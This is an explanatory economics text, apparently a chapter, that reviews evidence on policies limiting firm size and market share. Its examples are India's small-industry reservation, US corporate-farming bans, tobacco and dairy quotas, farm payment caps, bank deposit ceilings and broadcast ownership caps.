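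Martin and colleagues found that earlier growth in a product's employment or output did not predict when it came off the list, although the committee did consider recent product innovation when it made its recommendations. If officials had opened the fastest-growing products first, the estimated benefits of repeal would be exaggerated. The plant regressions resemble those that caused problems in the studies of bank branches, but the risk is smaller here because about two-thirds of the plants never made a reserved product and can serve as the comparison group.

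The number of plants making a product rose by nearly 15 percent after dereservation, so repeal did not simply concentrate each market in a few large firms. Employment in making the product rose by about 50 percent and output by about 35 percent. Some of this growth must have come at the expense of other products, so these figures are weak evidence about total employment.

### Jobs and output across the country

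For a broader measure, Martin and colleagues compared 339 districts. They calculated the share of each district's jobs in 2000 that were in products the government had opened by 2007, and estimated the relationship:

change in log employment = 0.785 × (share of jobs in dereserved products) + other factors

The average share was 0.076, so the average district gained about 6 percent in factory employment (0.785 × 0.076 ≈ 0.06). The estimate covers only registered plants. Martin and colleagues used separate surveys to check whether workers had moved into or out of small informal workshops, and found no statistically significant change.

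The same regression also estimates the effect of neighboring districts' exposure, and those estimates weaken the result. For employment the neighbor effect is −0.46, which suggests that some of the jobs moved from neighboring districts, though it could be due to chance. Taken at face value, and assuming that neighbors were equally exposed on average, it would reduce the employment gain from 6 percent to about 2.5 percent. For output the neighbor effect is negative, statistically significant, and larger in size than the effect of a district's own exposure (−0.96 against +0.74). The district comparison is therefore good evidence that factories expanded where the rule had been most important, but much weaker evidence that national output rose.

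García-Santana and Pijoan-Mas estimated the national effect by fitting a model similar to Guner and colleagues' to Indian data for 2001. In their model, managers can choose between reserved and unreserved products, and the ablest choose unreserved ones because they can build large firms making them. They estimated that the limit raises the price of reserved goods by 14 percent relative to other manufactured goods, and that workers making reserved goods have less than a third as much capital each as other manufacturing workers.

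Removing the limit raises output per worker by 123 percent in reserved goods, 6.8 percent in manufacturing and 2 percent in the whole economy. The national gain is smaller because reserved goods made up only about 4 percent of the economy, and because capital and able managers move into them from other industries. Most of the gain comes from additional investment, since manufactured goods, including machinery, become cheaper.

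The model compares two long-run situations and leaves out any losses during the move from one to the other. Its figure of 123 percent is also hard to reconcile with what happened. Martin and colleagues found that output per worker in making a dereserved product fell by about 12 percent, because employment grew faster than output. García-Santana and Pijoan-Mas cite a study by Bollard, Klenow and Sharma that found no significant change in the productivity of plants making the reserved goods. A few years may have been too short for large new factories to appear, and the plant surveys miss informal workshops, which the model includes. Until there is evidence over a longer period, the 2 percent national gain is best read as an estimate of what removing the rule could achieve.

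### What customers gained

*When Protection Ends* (Pahurkar and Soundararajan 2026) used the same survey and found that, on average, prices stayed the same or rose slightly after India opened reserved goods to large firms, a change that would normally lower prices. Quality improved, mostly at large and productive firms, and customers had more versions of each product. In industries where products differ little, firms competed by cutting prices.

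Pahurkar and Soundararajan infer quality from sales: if two firms charge the same price and one sells more, the method treats its product as better. By this measure, customers' gains between 2000 and 2007 were equivalent to a 78.3 percent fall in the prices of the reserved products, compared with 27.6 percent for products that had never been reserved. Pahurkar and Soundararajan attribute the difference to the reform. Their estimate is probably too high, because a large firm may also sell more by advertising or reaching more shops, and the method would count those sales as quality.

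## Farm policy: who may own a farm and how much it may produce

India's reservation rule let almost anyone make a reserved product as long as the factory stayed small. Nine American states, by contrast, barred most corporations from owning farms but let permitted owners grow as large as they liked. A production quota limits how much a farm may sell, usually regardless of who owns it. American tobacco growers and dairy farmers in Europe and Canada have worked under quotas for decades.

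### Keeping corporations out of farming

Kansas passed the first of the ownership laws in 1931 and North Dakota followed in 1932, when large corporate farms were growing on the Great Plains. According to the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains' *Anti-Corporate Farming Laws*, Iowa, Minnesota, Missouri, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Wisconsin adopted theirs in the 1970s, and Nebraska in 1982. Supporters argued that corporations had an unfair advantage because their shareholders could lose no more than they had invested, while unincorporated farmers could lose their homes, and because corporations could pay lower taxes.

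All these states exempt family corporations but define them differently. Iowa's main requirement is that the corporation earn at least 60 percent of its income from farming. Nebraska also required a family member to live or work on the farm.

Nebraska's law came from a petition, after bills had failed for most of a decade while corporations expanded. Thompson, who worked for groups that supported the law, writes in *Anti-Corporate Farming Laws as Environmental Policy* that by 1979 corporate operations held about 20 percent of the state's breeding sows, and that one company planned to sell another 365,000 hogs a year. In November 1982 voters approved the proposal, known as Initiative 300, by 290,377 to 224,555 (Ballotpedia, *Nebraska Initiative Measure 300, Restrict Farm Land Ownership Measure (1982)*).

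The amendment prohibited corporations and limited partnerships from acquiring farmland or engaging in farming, which included owning or feeding livestock. A family corporation was exempt if it met these conditions:

- Relatives no more distant than first cousins, or their spouses, held most of the voting stock.
- At least one of them lived on the farm or took part in its daily labor and management.
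- No shareholder was a nonresident foreigner, and almost none could be another company.

Nebraska's restrictions on corporate ownership of farm and ranch land exempt poultry farms, seed and sod growers, nonprofits and tribal corporations, among others, according to the full text on Justia's *Corporation acquiring an interest in real estate used for farming or ranching* page. Corporations that already farmed in the state could keep their land as long as they held it continuously.

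The amendment had unusually strong enforcement rules. If a court found a violation, it had to order the owner to sell the land within two years, and any land still unsold went to the state. If state officials failed to enforce the amendment, any citizen could sue. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance considers this right to sue the amendment's most significant feature. A neighboring farmer has a strong reason to sue a large meatpacker, even if an attorney general would rather not offend the company. The amendment stayed in force until federal courts held it invalid in 2005 and 2006.

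Initiative 300 did not limit farm size. A family could own a feedlot with 100,000 cattle, while two unrelated friends with equal shares could not incorporate a ranch with 50. The initiative could slow concentration only if the corporations it kept out would have built larger farms than the families who took their place, which is plausible. *Agricultural Industrialization, Anticorporate Farming Laws, and Rural Community Welfare* (Lyson and Welsh, 2005) reports that in 2002 the country's 1,075 nonfamily corporate farms with more than ten shareholders averaged over $5 million in product sales, compared with $670,000 for family corporations.

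### What happened to Nebraska's feedlots

Opponents of these laws expected them to hold back large, efficient farms by cutting off investors' money, and supporters who wanted to slow concentration hoped for much the same effect. Schroeter, Azzam and Aiken (2006), in *Anti-Corporate Farming Laws and Industry Structure*, tested for this effect in cattle feeding, the fattening of cattle on grain before slaughter.

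They sorted feedlots into seven classes by capacity, from under 1,000 cattle to 32,000 or more, and modeled how the share in each class changed from year to year. They then compared Nebraska before and after 1982 with Colorado, Kansas and Texas, which did not restrict corporate investment in cattle feeding, and controlled for other influences on feedlot size. Kansas had a corporate farming law, but it did not apply to feedlots.

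*Initiative 300 and the Structure of Nebraska's Cattle Feeding Industry* (Azzam 2002) found no statistical difference between Nebraska and three other states. The share of Nebraska's feedlots holding fewer than 1,000 cattle fell from 97 percent in 1980 to 86.6 percent in 2000, while the share with room for 1,000 to 3,999 cattle rose from 3.3 to nearly 9 percent. The other three states saw a similar shift, although their figures ended in 1995.

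Azzam gives three possible reasons. Corporations may not have wanted the investments that Nebraska banned, although anecdotal evidence suggests that nonfamily corporations were major owners of feedlots elsewhere. Many of Nebraska's feedlots may have belonged to grandfathered corporations, which could not buy more land but could sometimes add cattle to the land they had. And a family corporation could raise a good deal of money without breaking the rule by selling up to 49 percent of its stock to outsiders.

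The study measures shares of feedlots, which can differ greatly from shares of cattle. If 970 lots held 200 cattle each and 30 held 20,000 each, the small lots would be 97 percent of all lots but hold only 24 percent of the cattle. A law that kept a few giant feedlots out of the state could therefore matter a great deal to the industry and hardly change the shares of feedlots. Still, the result is better evidence than the simple counts both sides used. In a debate in the Nebraska Legislature, one speaker pointed out that the state had 65,000 farms in 1980 and 55,000 in 1994, while the average farm grew from 734 to 856 acres. These figures show that the law did not stop consolidation, but they cannot show whether it slowed it.

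The law may have had more effect on hog farming. Meatpackers and other large companies were expanding in hog production by owning the animals, which Initiative 300 prohibited even if a local farmer fed them. Thompson writes that Nebraska kept its hog farmers better than any other leading pork state and had a far larger share of its hogs on farms with under 1,000 animals. But Thompson doesn't account for other differences between the states, such as how many small hog farms each had to begin with.

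Opponents also argued that excluding corporate buyers lowered land prices, which did fall sharply in the farm crisis of the 1980s. Nebraska Studies' *Did I-300 Work?* records the supporters' answer that prices had fallen by about 25 percent in Nebraska and by 28 percent in Ohio, which had no such law. Comparing two states proves little, since they grow different crops on different soils. If the law did lower prices, it hurt retiring farmers and other sellers and helped young farmers buying their first land.

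Boomershine (2017) argues in *The Battle over America's Farmlands* that these laws can also hurt the families they protect, because a family farm may need a kind of company or partner that the law forbids in order to grow. The 49 percent rule made this less of a problem in Nebraska, but a family that needed more outside capital would have had to give up its exemption.

### Better-off counties

Lyson and Welsh asked whether the laws helped rural communities. Their question goes back to a 1946 study by the anthropologist Walter Goldschmidt, who compared two California towns and found a lower standard of living in the one surrounded by large farms.

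Lyson and Welsh compared 433 counties where farms covered at least 75 percent of the land and agriculture brought in at least half of gross receipts. Of these, 292 were in the nine states with ownership laws. The regression uses a single yes-or-no variable for the law and an index of large-scale farming, and controls for income, education, race, unionization and two farming regions.

The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much counties differ. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of counties lie within one standard deviation of the average. The table converts the coefficients into the difference between a county with the law and a similar county without it. The last column also controls for the same outcome in an earlier year.

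| | Difference around 1990 | Difference after controlling for earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Families in poverty | 0.38 lower | 0.22 lower |
| Unemployment | 0.42 lower | 0.20 lower |
| Farms making a cash gain | 0.58 higher | 0.52 higher |

These differences are fairly large, but the laws may not have caused them. The law varied only by state, so the study compares nine states with the rest, and the 433 counties provide much less independent evidence than 433 separate cases would. Anything else the nine states had in common, such as crops, settlement history or state spending, could produce the same result unless the controls captured it. Causation could also run the other way, because a state with many prosperous family farms has more voters who want to protect them. Most of the laws were in place before 1980, so the data contain no earlier period for comparison.

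Lyson and Welsh also conclude that the laws softened the harm that large-scale farming does to a community, because the link between large farms and poverty shrank from 0.25 to 0.10 when they added the law to the regression. But the link would also shrink if the states with laws had fewer industrial farms and, for unrelated reasons, less poverty. To test for a softening effect, they would have had to measure the link separately in states with and without the law. In the model that controls for earlier unemployment, adding the law even reversed the result, so that large-scale farming was associated with lower unemployment.

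The money for the research came from a grant to Friends of the Constitution, a Nebraska group that published a favorable report on these laws in 2002. The findings may still be right, but the funding is a reason to want independent confirmation.

The feedlot and county studies can both be right. A law can leave farms just as large while changing who owns them, and an owner who lives nearby is more likely to spend the profits in the local town. Lyson and Welsh think ownership matters more than scale. But the laws may have changed neither farm size nor ownership, and the nine states may have been better off for other reasons. The feedlot study is stronger because it follows Nebraska from before the law took effect. Together the studies suggest that an ownership rule is a poor way to slow the growth of farms, and that its benefit to communities is possible but unproven.

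### How a quota slows large producers

A production quota limits the total output of a farm product, usually to keep its price up. The government divides the total among farms according to what each produced in the past. If farmers cannot transfer their quota, every farm's share of the market stays the same, and an efficient farmer cannot expand because the rest of the total is already allotted to other farms.

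Once farmers can sell or lease quota, it has a price. Suppose milk sells for 40 cents a liter, and one more liter costs an efficient farm 28 cents to produce and an inefficient farm 36. The right to sell that liter is worth 12 cents a year to the first farm and 4 cents to the second. A permanent right is worth roughly:

quota price = yearly profit per unit ÷ (interest rate + yearly chance that the program ends)

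At 5 percent interest and no chance that the program ends, the right is worth $2.40 to the efficient farm and $0.80 to the other, so both gain if they trade at $2. If farmers think there is a 10 percent chance each year that the government will abolish quotas without compensation, the efficient farm will pay at most $0.80.

Trading quota lets production move to low-cost farms, which are often larger, but buying the quota is expensive. A farmer who wants to add 50 cows giving 8,000 liters each needs quota for 400,000 liters. At $2 a liter, that costs $800,000, before any spending on cows or barns. The interest alone is 10 cents a liter, which takes most of the 12-cent gain. The benefit of the high milk price therefore goes to whoever received the quota for free. A later buyer pays for that benefit in advance and earns only an ordinary return.

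### Tobacco after the buyout

The US government introduced tobacco quotas in the 1930s and attached them to particular farms. For decades, a grower who wanted more quota had to rent or buy land that came with it, or lease it from a nearby owner. Many quota owners had stopped growing tobacco and lived partly on the rent.

The government loosened these rules long before it abolished them. According to the U.S. Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service, owners of quota for flue-cured tobacco, the main cigarette type, could sell it to other growers in their county from 1982. From 1991, owners of quota for burley, the other main type, could sell it too, and Tennessee's growers could lease quota across county lines. Between 1997 and 2002 the number of tobacco farms in Tennessee fell by 35 percent, while production fell by only 23 percent. Mechanical harvesters and new curing barns would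 have favored larger farms in any case, but growers could use them fully only if they could get enough quota.

Congress ended the tobacco program in 2004 by buying the quotas. Tobacco manufacturers and importers funded payments of $7 a pound to quota owners and $3 a pound to active growers (Congressional Research Service, *Tobacco Quota Buyout Proposals in the 108th Congress* (2004)). An owner who also grew the tobacco received both, or $100,000 for a 10,000-pound quota. At 7 percent interest, $7 is worth as much as 49 cents a year forever, so the buyout treated the quota as a lasting source of rent. The buyout cost $10.1 billion, of which about $3.8 billion went to quota holders in North Carolina (Business North Carolina, *Some small farmers will take their leave* (2005)).

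Prices for both main types of tobacco fell by about a fifth in the first year without quotas. RFD-TV's *The Number of U.S. Tobacco Farms Is Going Up in Smoke* reports that the country had about 57,000 tobacco farms in 2002 and just under 3,000 in 2022, while the average area of tobacco on each rose from about seven acres to 70. These figures imply that the total area fell by roughly half, so falling demand for American tobacco explains part of the loss of farms, but it cannot explain the tenfold increase in average size.

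Foreman and McBride (2011) found that, among the tobacco growers who remained after 2004, flue-cured growers expanded their acreage faster than burley growers and invested more per farm. In Kentucky, where most growers raise burley, the farmers who entered after the buyout were younger and more productive than those who had left. The quota had therefore preserved thousands of small farms, partly by keeping more productive farmers out. Because of the buyout, the owners of those small farms did not bear the whole cost of the quota's removal.

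### Milk in Europe and Canada

The European Community introduced milk quotas in 1984, when it was paying to store large surpluses of butter and milk powder. If a country exceeded its quota, a farmer there could owe a levy that took most of the value of the extra milk. Governments chose how farmers could transfer quota. France tied it to land, and officials redistributed some of it to young farmers, while Britain and the Netherlands allowed a freer market. Around 2000, the right to sell a kilogram of milk every year cost Dutch farmers the equivalent of well over a euro, several times the price of the milk.

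Quotas did not stop small dairy farms from disappearing. West Germany had about 370,000 dairy farms in 1984, and reunified Germany had about 73,000 at the end of 2015, a loss of about 5 percent a year. By 2024 the number was about 50,000, a loss of a little over 4 percent a year since the quotas ended. The decline in Germany did not speed up after abolition, although a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence of abolition's effect.

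The European Union ended the quotas in 2015 without a buyout. Farmers had known the date for years, so their quota lost most of its value before then, as the formula predicts. The average farm price of milk fell from about 40 euro cents a kilogram at the start of 2014 to about 26 in mid-2016, then recovered. Higher production after the quotas ended, Russia's 2014 ban on European dairy products and weaker demand from China all contributed to the fall. Dutch farmers added so many cows that the country exceeded its limit on phosphate from manure. In 2018 the government introduced tradable phosphate rights, so farmers again had to buy permission from other farmers to expand.

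Canada has kept its dairy quotas since the early 1970s. The government limits production to what Canadians are expected to buy and charges tariffs of more than 200 percent on most dairy imports above a small allowance. Farmers trade quota in kilograms of butterfat a day, and a typical cow produces a little more than one. Ontario and Quebec cap the price at C$24,000 a kilogram. At that price, a farm with 100 kilograms a day holds quota worth C$2.4 million. In some western provinces, quota costs considerably more.

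Canada had well over 100,000 dairy farms around 1970 and has a little over 9,000 now. The number in the United States, which has no such quota, fell from about 650,000 to about 25,000 in the same period. Both countries therefore lost more than 90 percent of their dairy farms, but the remaining farms are much larger in the United States. A typical herd in either country had 20 cows or fewer in 1970, and the average is now about 100 in Canada and about 375 in the United States. Canada's quotas probably slowed the growth of the largest farms a great deal, but they did not preserve most of the small ones. The quotas also mean that Canadian shoppers usually pay more for milk and cheese than Americans do, and that a young farmer without family quota needs millions of dollars to start.

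### Capped payments and the ways around the cap

The United States also pays crop farmers when prices or revenues fall below a set level. These payments depend on land and past production, so larger farms receive more. Congress has tried to limit this by capping what each person can receive. If the cap works, it acts as a share limit, because owners who have reached it receive nothing more for additional land.

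Suppose a program pays $50 an acre and the cap is $125,000. A farmer with 10,000 acres receives $125,000, or $12.50 an acre, while a neighbor with 1,000 acres receives the full $50 an acre. If the larger farm reorganizes as a four-member partnership, its cap rises to $500,000 and the farm also receives $50 an acre.

GAO's *Farm Programs* (2018), a report by the auditing agency of Congress, describes how farms with many members collected far more than the limit for one person. Each member of a general partnership could receive up to $125,000 a year if "actively engaged in farming", which could include managing the farm. If one spouse qualified, the other could too. One operation had 34 members, 32 of them corporations, and received $3.7 million for 2015. The 50 operations with the highest payments averaged $884,495 each. In partnerships with 11 or more members, 85 percent of the money went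 to people who qualified through management alone, without claiming any physical work, compared with 13 percent in partnerships of two.

In 2015 USDA limited most nonfamily partnerships to three members who could qualify for payments through management. Congress had exempted operations made up entirely of family members, which accounted for 15 of the 19 high-payment operations GAO described in detail. As in Nebraska, an exemption meant for family farms also covered some very large ones.

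Congress has since raised the cap from $125,000 to $155,000, adjusted for inflation (USDA Farm Service Agency, *USDA Expands Payment Limitation and Payment Eligibility Provisions for Farmers*, 2026). Tidgren's *USDA Issues New Payment Limitation and Eligibility Rules* (2026) gives the adjusted figures as $160,000 for 2025 and $164,000 for 2026. From 2026, limited liability companies and some corporations can also claim a separate cap for each qualifying owner. In one of Tidgren's examples, two parents and their daughters own a company through two partnerships. The company's maximum before inflation is 4 × $155,000 = $620,000, up from $155,000 under the old rule. The change treats these companies like partnerships, but it also makes it easier for larger farms to claim several caps.

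### Did payments speed up consolidation?

Key and Roberts (2007), in *Cropland Concentrating Faster Where Payments Are Higher*, compared American ZIP codes from 1987 to 2002. They measured concentration by the midpoint farm size, with half the land in larger farms and half in smaller ones. This is a better measure than average size because the United States has many tiny farms. In an area with nine farms of 100 acres and one of 1,100, the average is 200 acres, but the midpoint is 1,100 because the large farm has more than half the land.

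*Agricultural Payments and Land Concentration* (Roberts and Key, 2008) found that land concentration rose by more than 60 percent in the ZIP codes with the highest agricultural payments in 1987, over $37.67 an acre. It rose by about 15 percent in those with the lowest payments, under $5.31 an acre, and fell in places that had received none. The pattern held within each region and nationally. Payments were still strongly associated with later concentration after Roberts and Key controlled for location, earlier concentration, sales per acre and the share of land in crops.

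Payments could have this effect by giving farmers cash and making banks more willing to lend to them, which would let those who wanted to expand buy or rent land sooner. But Key and Roberts stress that they have not shown causation. Flat, fertile land earns higher payments and also suits large machines, so new harvesters could have produced the same pattern. In their fuller report for the USDA Economic Research Service, they doubt that machinery explains it, because concentration rose steadily with each step up in payments. They would expect that from machinery only if its gains happened to follow payment levels closely.

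The same research found that farms with higher payments were more likely to survive. This could slow consolidation, since a farm that stays in business does not release its land to a neighbor. Consolidation also happened without these payments, as in hog farming, where farms were finishing two to three times as many animals as in the early 1990s. Payments may have sped up consolidation in crops, but they did not start it, and the evidence does not show how much a stricter cap would have slowed it.

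### Who farms the land now

Between 1987 and 2012, the midpoint size for American cropland rose from 650 to about 1,200 acres, according to USDA (2018). The share of cropland on farms with at least 2,000 acres of cropland rose from 15 to 36 percent. The 2022 census counted 1.9 million farms, 6.9 percent fewer than in 2017 (Choices' *Key Insights from the 2022 Census of Agriculture*). The number of farms fell in every size class that USDA (2024) lists except 5,000 acres or more, where it rose from about 26,000 to 27,000.

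*America's Farms and Ranches at a Glance* (Lacy, Fuller and colleagues 2026) summarizes the latest survey, which covers 2024. It classifies family farms as small if their gross income is under $350,000 and as large-scale if it is $1 million or more.

| Type of farm | Share of farms | Share of land | Share of output | Share of government payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small family | 86% | 40% | 17% | 46% |
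| Midsize family | 6% | 18% | 18% | 17% |
| Large-scale family | 5% | 33% | 50% | 27% |
| Nonfamily | 3% | 9% | 14% | 10% |

Small farms receive a much larger share of the payments than of output, mainly because they collect 73 percent of the money from a program that pays owners to take land out of production. Payments tied to crop prices and revenues go mostly to bigger farms. Large-scale family farms receive 46 percent of those, about in line with their share of output, and small farms receive 20 percent. A cap on payments that limited the largest farms should have made their share of this money noticeably smaller than their share of output. The comparison is rough, because many of the largest farms raise livestock or vegetables that these programs do not cover.

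The survey also helps explain why ownership laws had so little effect on farm size. Consolidation has taken place mostly among family farms. The 8,788 family farms with gross incomes of at least $5 million are 0.5 percent of all farms and produce 20 percent of the output, more than the 52,767 nonfamily farms combined. Some might fail Nebraska's old test, because USDA counts a farm as a family farm even if no owner lives or works there. But many would pass, and a state could fully enforce a law like Initiative 300 without slowing their growth.

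## Numerical ceilings on one owner's share

A share ceiling forbids any one owner to hold more than a set fraction of a market or of a scarce input. It limits the owner's size directly, whereas a cap on farm payments limits a subsidy but lets the farm keep growing. In the United States, share ceilings have covered bank deposits, broadcasting stations, mobile phone frequencies and fishing rights.

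If no firm may hold more than c percent of a market, the market must have at least 100/c firms, and its Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) cannot exceed 100 × c. A 10 percent ceiling therefore guarantees at least ten firms and an HHI of no more than 1,000. A 30 percent ceiling is much weaker, since three firms with 30 percent each and a fourth with 10 percent give an HHI of 2,800, which counts as highly concentrated.

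### What makes a ceiling bind

These guarantees depend on how officials write the rule. They have to choose what to count. A company that owns one television station in every city reaches the whole country, but if a tenth of viewers watch its stations, it has only 10 percent of the audience. Officials also have to decide who counts as one owner, because a company can run a station that belongs, on paper, to someone else. They have to decide whether the ceiling covers all growth or only mergers, and who can grant exceptions.

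When a ceiling begins to limit a firm matters as much as how the ceiling is worded. Suppose the largest firm has 2 percent of a market and doubles its share every four years. A 10 percent ceiling has no effect for the first nine years, then stops the firm's share from growing at all. If the aim is to give workers or smaller rivals time to adjust, the ceiling doesn't slow the firm during the years when they need that time.

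### Bank deposits

The Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 let banks expand across the country, but it generally bars regulators from approving a merger that would give a bank more than 10 percent of the country's deposits or more than 30 percent of a state's (PYMNTS, *House Bill Targets Market Concentration in Emergency Bank Rescues*, 2026).

The national ceiling constrained mergers. When Bank of America bought FleetBoston in 2004, the combined bank held just under 10 percent of deposits, so it had almost no room for another large purchase. But the ceiling does not cover growth from attracting customers. Tully (2023) reports in *JPMorgan clears the First Republic wreckage* that by 2014 JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo each held slightly more than 10 percent, partly because they had taken over failing companies in the 2008 crisis. Over the next eight years JPMorgan's deposits grew by 132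 percent and Bank of America's by 92 percent, while Wells Fargo's stayed flat.

Tully puts JPMorgan's share at 16.1 percent at the end of 2022. That is probably too high by the legal measure, which counts only deposits in the United States. JPMorgan's $2.2 trillion in deposits, some of them held abroad, equaled about 12 percent of the roughly $17.7 trillion that insured banks held in the country. By either measure, the bank had passed the ceiling without breaking the law.

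It makes sense to leave this kind of growth alone, because a bank at a strict ceiling would have to turn away new customers even if it offered better terms than its rivals. But depositors also choose the largest banks because they expect the government to rescue those banks, and growth for that reason is not a sign of better service. The ceiling has probably slowed the three largest banks somewhat since they reached it, because they could no longer buy healthy competitors.

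States could change or abolish the 30 percent ceiling, and many did. According to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance (ILSR), only Michigan and Utah had no ceiling in 1998. By 2008, 17 more states and the District of Columbia had dropped theirs, including California, New York and Florida. Seven states raised their ceilings and two, Kentucky and New Mexico, lowered them. The strictest remaining ceiling was Missouri's, at 13 percent. ILSR says many of the repeals came at the request of bank lobbyists and attracted no local press coverage, as Stigler's theory of regulation would predict.

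### The failing-bank exception

Regulators may waive the deposit ceilings when a bank is failing. In May 2023 they let JPMorgan buy First Republic, then the second-largest bank to fail in the United States. JPMorgan took on $92 billion in deposits, increasing its total by more than 4 percent. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) agreed to cover 80 percent of the losses on certain real estate loans and lent JPMorgan $50 billion.

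The law steers failed banks toward the largest buyers because the FDIC must normally choose the option that costs its insurance fund least, and a very large bank can usually afford to bid more. In a House debate (Congressional Record, 2026), Representative French Hill of Arkansas said that the biggest banks could always "bid $1 more". Representative Stephen Lynch of Massachusetts said that several midsize banks had tried to buy First Republic, and that JPMorgan had soon announced plans to close a quarter of First Republic's 84 branches.

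Lynch's bill, the Failing Bank Acquisition Fairness Act, passed the House in July 2026. It would allow a waiver only if regulators had clear and convincing evidence that the purchase was necessary to prevent serious economic disruption, and no sound bank below the ceiling had made a qualified bid. Regulators would have to explain each waiver to Congress within 30 days. The FDIC would also stop counting bids that would break the ceiling when it worked out which option was cheapest.

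Enforcing the ceiling this way could cost money. Suppose a giant bank's offer would cost the insurance fund $13 billion and a regional bank's offer would cost it $15 billion. Under the bill the regional bank would win, and the fund, which banks finance through their premiums, would lose an extra $2 billion. A related bill, described in American Banker's *Bipartisan agreement emerges on bank resolution reform*, would explicitly let the FDIC pass over the cheapest option if choosing it would increase consolidation.

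Emergency exceptions matter a great deal in banking because large banks can grow fastest during a crisis, as they did in the 1930s. A ceiling that regulators suspend in every crisis will fail to prevent much of the consolidation it was meant to stop.

### A second limit on banks, based on liabilities

The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 in response to the financial crisis, added a ceiling for all large financial companies. None may merge with or buy another company if the result would have more than 10 percent of the financial sector's liabilities. The Federal Reserve calculates the sector's total liabilities each year. The total is about $23.85 trillion from July 2026 through June 2027, according to Govly's *Federal Reserve System Notice* (2026), a repost of the Federal Register notice, so the ceiling is about $2.38 trillion. The total was $21.63 trillion in 2015, according to ABA Banking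 Journal's *Fed Calculates Liability Concentration Limit* (2015), so the ceiling has risen by only about 10 percent in 11 years.

This limit also allows internal growth. PRIA's *New Cap Bars Banks From Topping $2.38 Trillion* (2026), an online summary, wrongly describes the limit as a ban on growing past the threshold.

The definition of liabilities makes the ceiling looser than it sounds. For an American company, liabilities are roughly risk-weighted assets minus capital, and assets that regulators consider safe, such as government bonds, count for little or nothing. A bank with $4 trillion in assets might have $2 trillion after this weighting and $300 billion in capital. Its liabilities under this definition would be $1.7 trillion, or 7 percent of the total, even though it owed depositors and lenders more than twice that amount. The deposit ceiling is therefore likely to be stricter for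 a large American bank with many safe assets. The liabilities limit matters more for companies that lend and trade without taking many deposits.

### Radio before and after 1996

Until 1996, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, let one company own at most 20 AM and 20 FM radio stations nationwide. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 abolished this limit and loosened the local ceilings, so that one company could own up to eight stations in the largest markets.

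Companies began buying at once. In March 1996, a month after the act became law, every owner had fewer than 65 stations. By 2002 Clear Channel had about 1,200, more than a tenth of the commercial stations in the country. FCC staff found that the number of owners fell by a third over those six years, from about 5,100 to 3,400, while the number of stations rose by about 5 percent. The speed of the change is strong evidence that the national limit had held the largest companies back. Some of the consolidation was later reversed. Clear Channel's successor, iHeartMedia, went bankrupt in 2018 under the debt its owners had taken on, and it now has roughly 850 stations.

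The average market had about ten radio formats, such as country, news or classic rock, in both 1996 and 2002, although critics had expected consolidation to make radio more uniform. The economists Steven Berry and Joel Waldfogel compared markets before and after the act and found that consolidation increased the number of formats relative to the number of stations. This is plausible, because a company with two rock stations in one city is competing with itself and can gain listeners by switching one to country. But the number of formats is a crude measure of variety, because two stations with different labels may play many of the same songs, and the count would not reflect the loss of a local newsroom.

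Radio listeners pay nothing, so the relevant price is that of advertising. It rose by 68 percent after inflation between 1996 and 2001. An FCC staff study attributed only 3 or 4 percentage points of that rise to local concentration and most of the rest to the booming economy. Przemysław Jeziorski later modeled the whole merger wave up to 2006 and estimated that advertisers lost about $300 million a year while listeners were 0.9 percent better off. Advertisers were hurt most in small markets, where they had few other stations to choose from.

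These results mostly concern the looser local ceilings, since a merger between stations in two distant cities doesn't reduce anyone's choice of stations. The FCC (2026) cites its "positive" experience with radio as a reason to abolish the national television ceiling too. That experience suggests that national consolidation didn't harm listeners and advertisers much. But it doesn't show that the old limit was useless for keeping many separate owners, because the number of owners dropped as soon as Congress removed the limit.

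### Television: the 39 percent cap

U.S. television has had a national ownership limit since 1941. The FCC's *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission's Rules* (2026), the draft of the order repealing the limit, describes how it changed up to 2004.

| Year | Most that one owner could have | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 3 stations | FCC |
| 1944 | 5 stations | FCC |
| 1954 | 7 stations, at least 2 of them UHF | FCC |
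| 1985 | 12 stations, reaching 25% of households | FCC |
| 1996 | Any number, reaching 35% of households | Congress |
| 2003 | 45% of households | FCC |
| 2004 | 39% of households | Congress |
| 2026 | No fixed limit, from January 2027 | FCC |

The limits rose with almost every revision. The 39 percent figure was a compromise after the FCC tried to raise the limit to 45. Viacom, which owned CBS, and News Corporation, which owned Fox, were both already above 35 percent and just below 39. Congress thus set the ceiling at about the size of the largest owners, which let them keep all their stations but stopped them from growing.

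The main argument for the cap was that it protected local stations' bargaining power with the national networks. A network such as CBS reaches some cities through its own stations and others through independently owned affiliates. If networks could buy stations everywhere, they would no longer need the affiliates, which could then lose the power to replace a network program with a local one. In 2003 the FCC thought a cap was still necessary for this reason, though no longer for competition or diversity of opinion. It now argues that streaming has made the cap pointless, since networks can reach viewers without any stations.

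For owners other than the networks, the way the FCC counted households mattered more than the percentage. Analog stations on ultra-high-frequency (UHF) channels had weaker coverage than other stations, so from 1985 the FCC counted only half the households in a UHF station's area. With this discount, a company that owned only UHF stations could reach 78 percent of households and comply with a 39 percent cap. Digital broadcasting, which fully replaced analog at the large stations in 2009, ended the disadvantage. The FCC's *National Television Multiple Ownership Rule* (2016) abolished the discount but exempted existing groups that the change put over the limit. Eight months later, under new leadership, the FCC restored the discount. The cap stayed at 39 percent through both changes, but the share of households that a company with only UHF stations could reach fell from 78 percent to 39 and then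 returned to 78.

Owners also took advantage of the definition of ownership. Nexstar, the largest owner of local stations, sold the New York station WPIX to stay under the cap when it bought a rival in 2019. Mission Broadcasting later acquired the station, and Nexstar ran it. In 2024 the FCC proposed fining Nexstar $1.2 million, arguing that it controlled WPIX in practice and so had exceeded the cap.

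Under these rules, the number of stations that Sinclair, Nexstar, Gray, Tegna and Tribune owned, operated or serviced grew from 179 in 2004 to 443 in 2016, according to the Pew Research Center. So the 39 percent cap held the networks roughly where they were but did little to slow the other large groups until those groups approached 78 percent.

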